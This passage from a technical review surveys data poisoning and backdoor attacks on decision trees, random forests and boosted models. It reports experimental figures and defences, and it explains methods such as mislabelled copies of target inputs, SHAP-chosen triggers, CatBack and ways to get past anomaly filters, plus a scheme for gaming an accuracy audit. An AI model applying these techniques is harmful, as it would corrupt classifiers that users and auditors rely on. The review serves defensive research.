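These budgets far exceed what voting can certify. Even a unanimous vote among 40 classifiers is guaranteed to withstand at most 19 changed votes, whereas the attacker flipped more than 500 labels on Musk2. Bagging still improved the results, which shows that it can help in practice beyond the budget its guarantee covers. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) had earlier found that training on separate parts of the data and voting was also an effective defence for forests, but against flips chosen without a strategy.

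The attacker in these tests did not know about the defences. Timber chose its label flips to damage an ordinary forest, and the defender then cleaned the labels or used bagging. An attacker who expected label cleaning could flip records in clusters so that their false labels agreed with one another. The remaining losses in the table may therefore understate the damage such an attacker could do.

### What Timber leaves open

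In other respects, the experiments favour the attacker, who knows every training record and all the forest's settings. They don't show how much damage the flips would do if the attacker had to plan them on a different sample.

The forests were also small. A common default is 100 trees with bootstrap sampling, which leaves each record out of about 37 of them. In such a forest, one flip would seldom change the overall accuracy, so a greedy attacker would have less information for choosing among flips. A larger forest would also take longer to retrain.

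Timber changes only labels and is designed only to lower accuracy. Changing features or targeting particular predictions requires other methods. Calzavara and colleagues list both as future work, along with boosting.

### One wrong copy of the target

An attack on a single prediction can be much simpler. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the features of one future input and adds an exact copy of it, with the wrong label, to the training data. The attacker needs no other information about the data or the classifier. The paper is mainly about foundation models, but it also reports results for a random forest and CatBoost on 30 datasets with two classes and numeric features.

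The training sets had at most 2,400 records, and the mislabelled copy replaced one of them. Alparslan considered only inputs that the classifier had predicted correctly before the attack. One mislabelled copy reversed 98.7 per cent of these predictions for the random forest. Copies with the correct label reversed none, so the false label caused the change.

The attack almost always worked because of how forests sample their data. The forest had 100 trees, each grown on a bootstrap sample until its leaves were pure. The mislabelled copy of the target appears in about 63 per cent of those samples. In each tree grown on one of them, the target falls in the same leaf as the copy, and because that leaf is pure, the tree gives the target the wrong label. About 63 trees therefore vote for the wrong class, which is enough for a majority. The chance that the copy reaches too few trees for a majority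 is below 1 per cent.

This is the same figure of 63 votes that prevented the earlier voting calculation from certifying an ordinary forest against even one bad record. That calculation assumed the worst case, but an attacker who can copy the target achieves it almost every time. The attack failed on only 16 inputs, each of which already had a genuine duplicate with the correct label in the training data.

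One copy was less effective against CatBoost, which used 1,000 trees of depth six, so the copy usually shared its leaves with correctly labelled records. One copy reversed 52 per cent of predictions, two reversed 80 per cent, three reversed 93 per cent and five reversed 99 per cent. The success rate with one copy ranged from 10 to 100 per cent across datasets, reaching 100 per cent on three, including the two with the smallest training sets. With logistic regression, which has no leaves to isolate the copy, one copy reversed only 1.8 per cent of predictions.

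The foundation models performed well on the 30 datasets, so these percentages may not hold for tabular data in general. Alparslan also notes that more strongly regularised classifiers might be harder to attack. For example, a minimum leaf size of five would help protect a tree, since a single copy could rarely outvote the other points in the target's leaf if all the genuine labels in that region agreed.

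The user can also find an exact copy easily by checking, before each prediction, whether the training data contain a record with the same features. In the experiments, this check detected every mislabelled copy. It also raised an alarm for 2 per cent of ordinary inputs on average, and for 29 per cent on one mammography dataset. A near copy would escape this check but might still fall in the same leaf as the target. Nearest-neighbour cleaning should repair a single near copy if the surrounding labels are correct, but an attacker could prevent the repair by using several.

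### Attacks on boosted trees

An attacker can damage a boosted model without retraining it for every label flip by using an attack designed for another kind of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested attacks designed for foundation models, including one that flips the labels of the most central records, on XGBoost and the foundation model TabICL across 24 datasets. Hub poisoning reduced XGBoost's average score from 0.862 to 0.814, and boundary poisoning reduced it to 0.840. TabICL's average score fell from 0.888 to 0.855 and 0.877, respectively. These attacks were not tailored to how boosted trees learn, so the results may underestimate the damage a dedicated attack could do.

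Examples made for evasion attacks can also be used as poison. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) took programs altered to fool a malware detector and added them to the training data of a LightGBM classifier until they made up 10 per cent of it. With one of the tools used to alter the programs, altered malware was more effective as poison than altered harmless software. This attack also aimed to cause errors in general, not to change the classification of one chosen program.

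### When the attacker writes the whole training set

The company that trains a classifier can also exploit the way trees form boxes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The paper distinguishes this from data poisoning because the attacker owns the model and controls all the training data.

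If the insurer knows the audit records in advance, it puts them into the training set with their true labels. For each feature of each audit record, it then adds two records, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value, and labels both "reject". With 30 features, that adds 60 records around each audit record. A CART tree grown until its leaves are pure has to enclose each approved claim in its own tiny box. Luck and colleagues prove that the tree can approve a claim only if each of the claim's features lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that feature's value in the same audit record.

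The tree classifies every audit record correctly but rejects almost every new claim. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and less than 30 per cent on new data from the same source. A cryptographic proof that the company trained the tree correctly would not reveal the problem, because only the data were false. A minimum leaf size might not help either, since the insurer could add several copies of each audit record. The audit has to use records that the company could not have seen before it committed to the model.

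## Comparisons of trees with other classifiers under poisoning

The attacks in the previous section mostly exploit the way trees learn. To compare trees with other classifiers, researchers need an attack that works on all of them. They usually choose random label flipping because it requires no knowledge of the classifier. Their results differ on how well forests withstand it.

### Random flips on images

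Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a random forest of 100 trees with two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. They used two sets of small greyscale images with ten classes each, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing of Fashion-MNIST. From each set they drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. They gave 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost.

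| Images and share of labels flipped | Random forest | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 0.55 | 2.40 | 2.75 |
| MNIST, 10% | 0.35 | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| MNIST, 20% | 0.75 | 7.05 | 4.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | 0.70 | 1.90 | 5.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 0.60 | 3.20 | 6.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 0.20 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

The forest was also the most accurate classifier before the attack, with 94.75 per cent on MNIST and 84.55 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Its largest loss of accuracy was equivalent to 15 test images, compared with 141 for logistic regression. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed and report no repeated runs, so the differences among the forest's six figures mean little. On Fashion-MNIST, it lost less accuracy with 20 per cent of labels flipped than with 5 per cent. The gap between the forest and the linear classifiers is much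 wider and appears in every row.

Having ten classes probably helped the forest. If an attacker randomly flips 20 per cent of the labels in a region where every image shows a seven, 80 per cent of the labels there are still right, and each wrong digit has only about 2 per cent. With two classes, the one wrong class would have the full 20 per cent.

### Random flips on malware

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained ten classifiers to sort 8,054 samples of Windows malware into seven families. The tree-based classifiers used features drawn from the sequence of machine instructions in each program. They flipped between 10 and 100 per cent of the training labels, with the same share flipped in each family.

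With no labels flipped, the random forest was among the five best classifiers, all of which were about 98 per cent accurate or better. But its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60 per cent of the labels were false, and Bhargava and Stamp judged it the least robust classifier they tested. The support vector machine's accuracy barely changed until more than 60 per cent of the labels were false, and a small neural network did slightly better.

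The three boosting methods also differed in robustness. Bhargava and Stamp expected all three to lose accuracy, because a new tree may be fitted to correct a false label as if it were an error. XGBoost and LightGBM lost accuracy much as the forest did, though XGBoost was slightly more robust. An ordinary gradient boosting machine was about as robust as the neural network. If the experiments used default settings, the size of the trees could explain the difference. By default, scikit-learn's standard gradient boosting program grows trees of depth 3, whereas XGBoost allows a depth of 6 and LightGBM up to 31 leaves, so both can isolate false labels in smaller boxes.

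The paper presents most of these results as graphs and mentions no repeated runs. Its introduction also describes flipping labels in the test set, while its account of the method describes flipping training labels. The results fit the second description, because false test labels would have lowered the measured accuracy of every good classifier roughly in proportion to the share flipped, and the support vector machine's accuracy stayed level. Three of the seven families supply 97 per cent of the samples, so overall accuracy barely depends on the other four.

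### How leaves and votes absorb random flips

Random flips rarely change which split a tree chooses near its root. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker flips each label with probability $q$. If a share $p$ of the records on one side of a split is truly positive, the expected share after the attack is $q+(1-2q)p$. The difference between the two sides therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$. The Gini gain of a split depends on the square of that difference, so the gain of every candidate split shrinks by about

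$$(1-2q)^2.$$

When 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, every split keeps about 64 per cent of its gain, and the best split usually stays the best. In the earlier 100-record example, by contrast, the attacker chose both flips to lower the gain of feature A and raise that of feature B.

Once the splits are in place, most false labels do not change a leaf's prediction, because the true labels in the leaf outnumber them. The table shows the probability that random flips give a leaf a false majority, assuming that all its true labels agree and its boundaries do not move.

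| Records in the leaf | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 11.3% |

Many forests grow their trees until the leaves are pure. Each leaf then often holds only a few records, so the forest depends more on the vote among trees. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels are false and each tree has a 20 per cent chance of misclassifying a particular input. If the trees erred independently, the chance that more than half of 100 trees would be wrong would be less than one in a billion. If every tree put the input in a leaf with the same training record, all the trees would be wrong whenever that record's label was false. The forest would then have an error rate of 20 per cent, no better than a single tree.

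This could help explain why the image and malware results differ. If a test program closely resembles one training program, most trees may put both in the same leaf. Accuracy would then fall in proportion to the share of flipped labels, much as it did in the malware experiment. The same thing happened when an attacker added a mislabelled copy of the target. Handwritten digits vary in more ways, and trees that test different pixels are more likely to match a test image with different training records. Neither pair of researchers tested this explanation.

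### A single tree compared with a forest

In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) tested a single decision tree as well as a forest. They flipped 5 to 25 per cent of the labels at random in four cybersecurity datasets of 1,367 to 692,703 records. On UNSW-NB15, which contains 82,332 network traffic records, flipping 15 per cent of the labels reduced the tree's accuracy by 15.04 per cent and the forest's by 8.5 per cent. The tree's loss is close to the share of labels flipped, as expected from the table above for leaves with one record.

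The attack also changed how much the tree relied on each feature. On BotDroid, the smallest dataset, one feature accounted for 90 per cent of the tree's total improvement in purity before the attack. Its share fell to 61 per cent with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, and to 60 per cent with 15 per cent flipped. Random flips shrink the gain of the early splits, and the tree then makes many small splits on other features to separate the false labels. A fall in the leading feature's importance therefore doesn't show that the root of the tree changed.

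Paracha and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the number of neighbours has much the same role as the number of records in a leaf. With a quarter of the BotDroid labels flipped, it was 69 per cent accurate using 3 neighbours and 89 per cent accurate using 15. On clean data, using 15 neighbours instead of 3 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is indirect evidence that larger leaves would make a tree more resistant to random label flips.

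Their results for the support vector machine and naive Bayes are less reliable. The attack success rates they report for these two classifiers are identical at every level of poisoning on all four datasets, which suggests a copying error. The comparison between the tree and the forest does not depend on those figures.

### Many forests instead of one

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* measured how much random flipping harms an ordinary forest in two-class problems. The researchers balanced the classes and averaged each experiment over five runs. They also tested a version of partition aggregation, the voting method described earlier, with 3 to 21 forests. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one ordinary forest and groups of 3 and 21 forests. The training sets had 1,628 records for Musk2 (molecules), 11,607 for the Android malware data and 2,901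 for Spambase.

| Dataset | Forests | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| Musk2 | 3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 80.2 |
| Musk2 | 21 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| Android malware | 1 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 92.2 | 82.8 |
| Android malware | 3 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Android malware | 21 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
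| Spambase | 1 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Spambase | 3 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Spambase | 21 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 90.1 |

With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the ordinary forest lost 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points on these datasets, several times its loss on the images with ten classes. At 35 per cent, it lost about 22 points on Musk2 and on the Android data. Random flips can therefore greatly reduce a forest's accuracy, but only when the attacker controls an implausibly large share of the labels. Choosing which labels to flip does much more damage. Timber cut accuracy on Spambase by 13 points at 10 per cent, although it attacked smaller forests and flipped only positive labels.

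Dividing the data helps because each false label reaches only one forest, so the forests make more independent errors than the trees of a single forest do. The share of false labels stays about the same in every part. With 21 forests, each trained on much less data, accuracy on clean data fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points. With 10 per cent of the Spambase labels flipped, the ordinary forest was still more accurate than the 21 forests, and the group of three was more accurate than either. The best number of forests therefore depends on how much poisoning the user expects.

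The method groups records by a hash of their features, then assigns the records in each group to the forests in turn so that every forest gets the same amount of data. Flipping a label still affects only one forest, but inserting one record can shift later records in its group to different forests, which weakens the kind of guarantee described earlier for hashed voting.

The researchers also changed features at random without changing the labels. They set values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside their normal range. None of these changes substantially reduced the ordinary forest's accuracy, even when they altered up to 35 per cent of the features in up to 35 per cent of the records. Some of the changes had no effect on the data because, for example, about 92 per cent of the values in the Android data were already zero.

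### Injected medical records

Attacks other than random flipping also work on many kinds of classifier. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) described a single procedure for generating false medical records and tested it on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The added records could make a classifier more likely to give a particular diagnosis, or simply cause errors. The attacker needed only summary statistics of the training data. In some cases the attack worked without any access to the data, but less effectively.

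As a defence, Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues tracked several measures of accuracy and looked for unusual changes. This can reveal an attack that causes errors throughout the data, but it may miss one that harms only a small group of patients.

### What overall accuracy conceals

The forest's losses of less than one percentage point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST don't rule out severe damage to a small group, which a low average error can hide.

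Other summary measures can reveal more than accuracy, but they also average over many inputs. In a doctoral thesis, Paracha (2026) tested a defence called SecureLearn on decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes and neural networks. Under three poisoning attacks, accuracy always stayed above 90 per cent, but Paracha reports only that recall and F1 stayed above 75 per cent.

The subpopulation experiments by Jagielski and colleagues show how unevenly poisoning can damage a classifier's performance. One experiment used UCI Adult, a set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier, a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, was 83.7 per cent accurate before the attack. The researchers divided the population into 100 clusters of similar people and attacked one cluster at a time by adding mislabelled records of people in that cluster.

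Adding 48 records raised the error rate in the worst-hit cluster by 66.7 percentage points. Error rates in the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of 36.7 points, with about 45 added records each. In a similar test with fewer added records, error rates outside the five worst-hit groups rose by an average of only 1.4 points.

The figure for the worst cluster probably overstates what an attacker could expect. A cluster this small has few members in the test data, so a handful of predictions can change its error rate a lot. Choosing the worst of 100 clusters also favours those with unusually high results. But the attack also worked on groups that Jagielski and colleagues defined by education, race and gender. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent.

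### Which groups are easiest to attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many added records it takes to harm a group. They trained a linear support vector machine on a balanced version of the same census data, with 15,682 training records. They defined groups by up to three features, such as occupation, sex and relationship status. An attack succeeded if the classifier wrongly predicted a high income for at least half of the group's low earners. Reaching that threshold required some poisoning in 2,736 groups.

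The number of records needed varied widely, even between similar groups. Among women in clerical jobs, the attacker had to add records equal to 7 per cent of the training data (about 1,100 records) to harm those recorded as "not in family", but only 2 per cent (about 310) to harm those recorded as "unmarried". The two groups were of similar size, and the classifier had been right about everyone in both before the attack.

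Across all the groups, a group tended to be harder to harm the worse a linear classifier had to fit the clean data as a whole in order to misclassify that group. If moving the boundary past the group also changes predictions for many other people, their records pull the boundary back, and the attacker has to add more records to overcome them. A group's size and its accuracy before the attack did not predict this difficulty well.

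A decision tree, by contrast, can separate a group such as unmarried women in clerical jobs with three tests and change the prediction only there. Suppose the training data has 150 low earners and 50 high earners in this group, and the tree gives the group its own leaf. By the earlier formula, an attacker must add 101 records labelled as high earners to reverse the prediction, or about 0.6 per cent of the training data. The formula also implies that a group is easier to attack if it already contains more high earners. Rose and colleagues found the same pattern for the linear classifier in a selection of similar groups.

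The tests that make a group easy to describe could therefore also make it easy to attack, unless a depth limit or pruning merges the group with its neighbours. Rose and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their results extend to more complex classifiers, and Jagielski and colleagues tested only neural networks. None of the comparisons that included trees measured how damage varied among groups. The closest evidence for trees is the uneven coverage of certificates on COMPAS, described earlier, but those certificates show which predictions the researchers could prove safe, not which ones an attack changed.

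### From experiments to deployed systems

In all these studies, the researchers poisoned the data themselves, so the results show what an attack could do to a classifier but not how often anyone has poisoned a tree or a set of rules in use. Jagielski and colleagues cite a survey in which companies named poisoning among the threats to their machine-learning systems that worried them most, but such a survey does not measure how many attacks have taken place.

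## Backdoor experiments on tree ensembles

A backdoor attack worked on the same random forests that lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to random label flips. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white patch in one corner of 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images and gave all of these the same label. They then added the patch to test images from the other nine classes and measured the attack success rate, the share of these images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class. The success rate against the forest was 100 per cent on the digits at every poisoning rate and at least 99.2 per cent on the clothing. Accuracy on ordinary images never fell by more than 0.7 points. The attack also worked on the two linear classifiers, with success rates of at least 96.7 per cent.

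### A box that few clean records enter

A decision tree learns a trigger by putting inputs that contain it in a separate leaf. In a hypothetical example, the training data contain 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs. Feature A occurs in 450 of the malicious programs and 50 of the harmless ones, and feature T, the trigger, occurs in none. The attacker adds ten malicious programs that have both features and labels them harmless.

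| Split | Malicious/harmless labels with the feature | Malicious/harmless labels without it | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the root | 450/60 | 50/450 | 0.504 |
| T, at the root | 0/10 | 500/500 | 0.010 |
| T, among programs with A | 0/10 | 450/50 | 0.063 |

The tree tests A first. If no other feature offers more than 0.063 among the programs with A, it tests T next. Any malicious program with both features then reaches a leaf that holds ten false records and no true ones, so the tree classifies it as harmless. Predictions for programs without T don't change, so accuracy doesn't drop on a test set without the trigger.

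An attacker needs more poisoned records when clean records with the other label fall in the trigger's box, because the poisoned records have to outvote them. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) chose a trigger that almost no clean record had. They trained random forests of 100 trees to detect network attacks from connection records. The trigger was a slight variation in a packet header field that normally keeps one value throughout a connection. Only 7 of more than two million connections in the UNSW-NB15 data had any such variation, so eight false records in the same leaf would outvote them all. In a second dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, 965 of 2.3 million connections had it. The backdoor always worked on both datasets, and accuracy on ordinary traffic was 99.0 per cent on UNSW-NB15 and 99.7 per cent on CIC-IDS-2017.

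### Where the trigger comes in the order of tests

In the invented example, a tree limited to one test would split on A and never test T, so the backdoor would fail. It would also fail if the depth limit allowed two tests and the tree used another feature for the second. Feature prioritisation therefore determines whether the tree tests the trigger at all.

However, a trigger's success depends on how the features rank after poisoning. The corner pixels of the handwritten digits are almost always black, so splitting on them is of almost no use to a forest trained on clean images. The poisoned images gave those pixels a high information gain, and the forest learned the trigger perfectly. A feature that the clean model ignores can therefore be a good place for a trigger if the learner has enough depth left to use it.

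Each node in a random forest considers only a random subset of the features, so it may not consider any of the trigger pixels. With 784 pixels, the usual default is 28 per node. The patch covered nine pixels, so a node had about a 28 per cent chance of considering at least one of them. Over ten nodes on the same path, the chance rises to about 96 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for a one-pixel trigger. Spreading the trigger over several features therefore makes it more likely that a tree will consider at least part of it.

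A trigger that changes a highly ranked feature can work even without poisoning. If the root splits on feature A and the trigger removes A from a malicious program, the program takes the other branch, and even an unpoisoned tree classifies it as harmless. An experiment therefore needs to test the trigger on an unpoisoned model to distinguish this kind of evasion from the effect of poisoning.

Evidence is mixed on how much a feature's importance rank affects the success of an attack. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested mainly neural networks but also XGBoost. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, they found only a weak relation between a feature's importance and the attack's success, with a slight advantage for the most important features.

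### Poisoning a malware classifier with harmless programs

Security companies often train malware classifiers on files that anyone can submit, with labels supplied by existing antivirus programs. An attacker can therefore add files but can't choose their labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, described a backdoor attack for this situation. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain the trigger, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. Once a classifier has learned to associate the trigger with harmless software, the attacker puts the trigger into malware so that the classifier will label it harmless. Red herring attacks were a forerunner of this method.

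The main target was a LightGBM model with 100 trees of 31 leaves each. It was trained on 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, described by 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues chose the trigger's features using SHAP values, which estimate how far each feature pushes a given prediction towards one class or the other. They summed the absolute values over the whole dataset and took the features with the largest totals. In the most effective version, they gave these features values that were common in the data but had little influence on the prediction, so there was little existing evidence to outweigh the effect of the poisoned programs.

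The table shows the percentage of triggered malware that the poisoned model still detected. The test used only malware that the clean model had recognised, so the starting point is 100 per cent.

| Features in the trigger | 0.25% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 30.9 | 10.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

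Accuracy on ordinary programs stayed at about 98.6 per cent in every case. Detection falls steadily along each row. The trigger has the same number of features throughout a row, so this is good evidence that the poisoned records caused much of the damage. Detection also falls from the top to the bottom of each column, as expected from the box account, because fewer clean records share a combination of 16 values than a combination of 4.

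A neural network trained on the same data was harder to attack. With 16 features and 1 per cent poisoning, it detected 36.8 per cent of the triggered malware, compared with 0.02 per cent for LightGBM. The attack needed 128 features to bring the network's detection rate below 2 per cent. This is probably because a tree can isolate a few unusual values with a few tests and ignore the program's other features, whereas the network weighs all the features together.

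The attacker doesn't need the victim's model or all of its training data. A 16-feature trigger designed on the neural network lowered LightGBM's detection by about 82 percentage points. A trigger designed with a fifth of the training data worked almost as well as one designed with all of it.

### CatBack

Tables often mix numbers with categories such as occupation, and a gradient search can't move smoothly from "clerk" to "farmer". Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, dealt with this by turning each category into a number based on how often it occurs. If a category occurs $c$ times and the most frequent one in the same column occurs $c_{\max}$ times, its number is

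$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}.$$

The most frequent category becomes 0, and a category that occurs only once becomes 1. In their example, four categories have counts of 50, 50, 30 and 20. The first two would both become 0, so the second gets a small offset, and the results are 0, 0.01, 0.41 and 0.61. Because every category then has its own number, a lookup table can convert the numbers back to categories.

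The attacker trains a neural network on the converted data and searches for a single set of changes that, when added to a record, makes the network predict the target class. The search also favours changes that keep records close to the most common values. The attacker caps values at the limits of each feature's normal range and rounds category numbers to the nearest real category. The attacker then applies the changes to a small share of the training records, relabels those records and converts the table back to its original form.

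XGBoost provides no gradients for such a search, so Tajalli and colleagues designed the trigger on TabNet, a neural network for tables, and then used that trigger to poison XGBoost's training data. They tested the attack on Adult Census Income (ACI), the US census data used in the subpopulation experiments described earlier. XGBoost's accuracy was 85.18 per cent without poisoning and 85.09 per cent with 1 per cent of the records poisoned, about 260 people. The attack success rate was 99.11 per cent for target label 0. About 76 per cent of the people in the data already belong to that class, so target label 1 is the more demanding test, and the success rate for it was 98.50 per cent.

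With 1 per cent of the records poisoned, the lowest success rate for XGBoost was 93.55 per cent, on a bank's marketing data. An attacker who had only a tenth of the data for designing the trigger did less well, succeeding 95.35 per cent of the time on the census data and 82.69 per cent on the bank data with 2 per cent of the records poisoned.

CatBack also worked against Google's AutoML service, with success rates of 97 to 100 per cent, and the platform gave no warning. AutoML selects and trains its models automatically, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work on trees in particular.

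### Simple triggers work as well on XGBoost

Tajalli and colleagues compared CatBack with two simpler attacks. One, adapted from an image backdoor, set some features to random values within their normal range. The other, from Pleiter and colleagues, set the three most important features to their most common values. The table shows the attack success rates on XGBoost with 2 per cent of the records poisoned and target label 1.

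| Dataset | Random values | Most common values | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 99.98 | 18.61 | 99.51 |
| Bank marketing | 99.73 | 99.31 | 97.27 |
| Forest cover | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Credit card fraud | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Against XGBoost, which learned whatever unusual pattern it was given, random trigger values did at least as well as CatBack on every dataset. CatBack's careful search for a trigger helped against some of the neural networks. On the census data, it reached 97 per cent on TabNet, while random values reached only 53 per cent.

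The failure of common values on the census data also fits the box account. If 5,000 of the 26,000 training records already shared the three values, and most of them belonged to the other class, the 520 poisoned records would fall in the same box as those records unless the tree could separate them by another feature. On the other datasets, the same method may have produced a rarer combination of values.

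CatBack's trigger is designed to change the predictions of an unpoisoned neural network, so it might also fool an unpoisoned XGBoost model. The success rates reported for XGBoost all come from poisoned models, so they may partly reflect this evasion effect. Random trigger values aren't designed to fool a clean model, so their success suggests that poisoning alone is enough. Testing CatBack's trigger on a clean XGBoost model would show how much evasion contributes to CatBack's success rates.

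### Looking for the poisoned records

A defender can search the training data for poisoned records before training. Severi and colleagues tried this with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and flags the records that become separated from the rest soonest. They ran Isolation Forest on only the 32 most important features, assuming the defender knew that the attacker would use important ones. The table shows the results for LightGBM with 6,000 poisoned programs and a trigger made up of 17 features that an attacker can readily change in a real program.

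| Values in the trigger | Malware detected before filtering | Malware detected after filtering | Poisoned programs removed | Clean harmless programs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare ones | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Common ones with little influence | 55.8% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| A combination found in real harmless programs | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |

The filter found every poisoned program in the first two rows, but also removed about 4 per cent of the clean harmless ones. When run on all 2,351 features, the same algorithm found only about 1 per cent of the poisoned programs. The filter also failed in the third row, where the attacker had chosen a combination of values that real programs already had. Of the 6,000 programs with this trigger, a filter based on clustering removed only 1,607, and one based on a statistical signature of poisoned data removed only 328.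 The disguise made the attack weaker, however, since the model still detected 83 per cent of the triggered malware.

CatBack avoids such filters more easily. On the census data, Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, the same number that Tajalli and colleagues had poisoned, and all 520 were clean. A random selection of 520 records would have included about 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned records must have looked more ordinary than the clean ones, which makes sense because the search had kept them close to the most common values. A combination of common values can still be rare enough to have its own box. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, flagged 56 per cent of the clean records and only 18 per cent of the poisoned ones.

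Three of the other defences that CatBack defeated, Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and Fine-Pruning, are made for neural networks. Their failure says nothing about XGBoost.

### Looking at the leaves and splits

Trees offer a defence that neural networks lack, because a backdoor needs leaves and a defender can count how many clean records reach each one. Bachl and colleagues passed a clean validation set through their forests and deleted the least-used leaves first. When two leaves were used equally often, they deleted the one nearer the root, assuming that a backdoor needs fewer tests than a genuine pattern. In the invented example, no clean program reaches the leaf for A and T together. With that leaf deleted, the tree again classifies malware carrying the trigger as malicious.

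On UNSW-NB15, this pruning brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Accuracy was still above 99 per cent after 90 per cent of the leaves were removed, and the method worked even with a hundredth of the validation data. On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30 per cent of triggered attacks still went undetected. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to clean connections with the same variation in the header field, which kept some of the backdoor's leaves in use.

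An attacker could exploit that weakness with a combination of values found in real harmless programs. Severi and colleagues report that when they chose values with their joint method, hundreds or thousands of clean programs shared the trigger, so many clean programs might also reach its leaves. Boosted trees raise a further difficulty because they sum contributions from many trees, so the trigger's effect could be spread over dozens of leaves that ordinary records also use. Bachl and colleagues tested only forests, and their method, like any pruning, would also delete leaves that describe rare but genuine cases.

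A minimum leaf size helps against a single mislabelled copy but gives little protection here, because 260 poisoned records can meet even a minimum of 20. The voting certificates described earlier do not cover this attack either, since a unanimous vote of 50 trees covers at most 24 injected records.

The defender can also inspect how the model uses each feature. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value in every record, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. The method works for both forests and neural networks. In Bachl and colleagues' plots for a neural network, the average prediction of an attack dropped sharply when the header field varied slightly, which no expert would expect. The plots also showed a strange dependence on the field's average value, which came from the way the datasets had been recorded. An odd curve is therefore a reason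 to investigate, but its cause may be a flaw that nobody planted. The plots could also miss a trigger that needs eight values at once, because changing any one of them alone may have hardly any effect.

In a single small tree, a person could read the trigger as a path with an implausible set of tests. A forest has too many paths to read by hand, so a program would have to extract them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes EKiML, a tool that plants backdoors in trees and forests, either by adding training examples or by editing the saved tree. It can also detect backdoors by reconstructing the planted rule. Checking the training data would not reveal a backdoor added by editing the tree, so a user who gets a finished model from someone else has to examine the model itself.

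### Whether the attacker can supply the trigger

Every backdoor requires the attacker to control some feature values at prediction time. A malware author writes the whole file but still can't change many of its features freely. Of the 2,351 features in the Windows data, Severi and colleagues could edit only 35 directly, and only 17 of those without affecting other features. When the attacker could change only these 17 and poisoned 1 per cent of the training data, LightGBM still detected 55.8 per cent of the triggered malware, compared with 2.8 per cent when the attacker could set any eight features.

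They also tried to add the trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, and ran the modified programs in an isolated test environment. They succeeded with 75 of the harmless programs, all of which were still judged harmless. Of the malicious ones, 47 still behaved maliciously, which is enough for an attacker with plenty of malware to choose from. In a similar test on PDF files, with 30 features that the attacker could change, a random forest poisoned at 1.5 per cent detected only 21 per cent of triggered malicious files on average, though results varied widely at lower poisoning rates.

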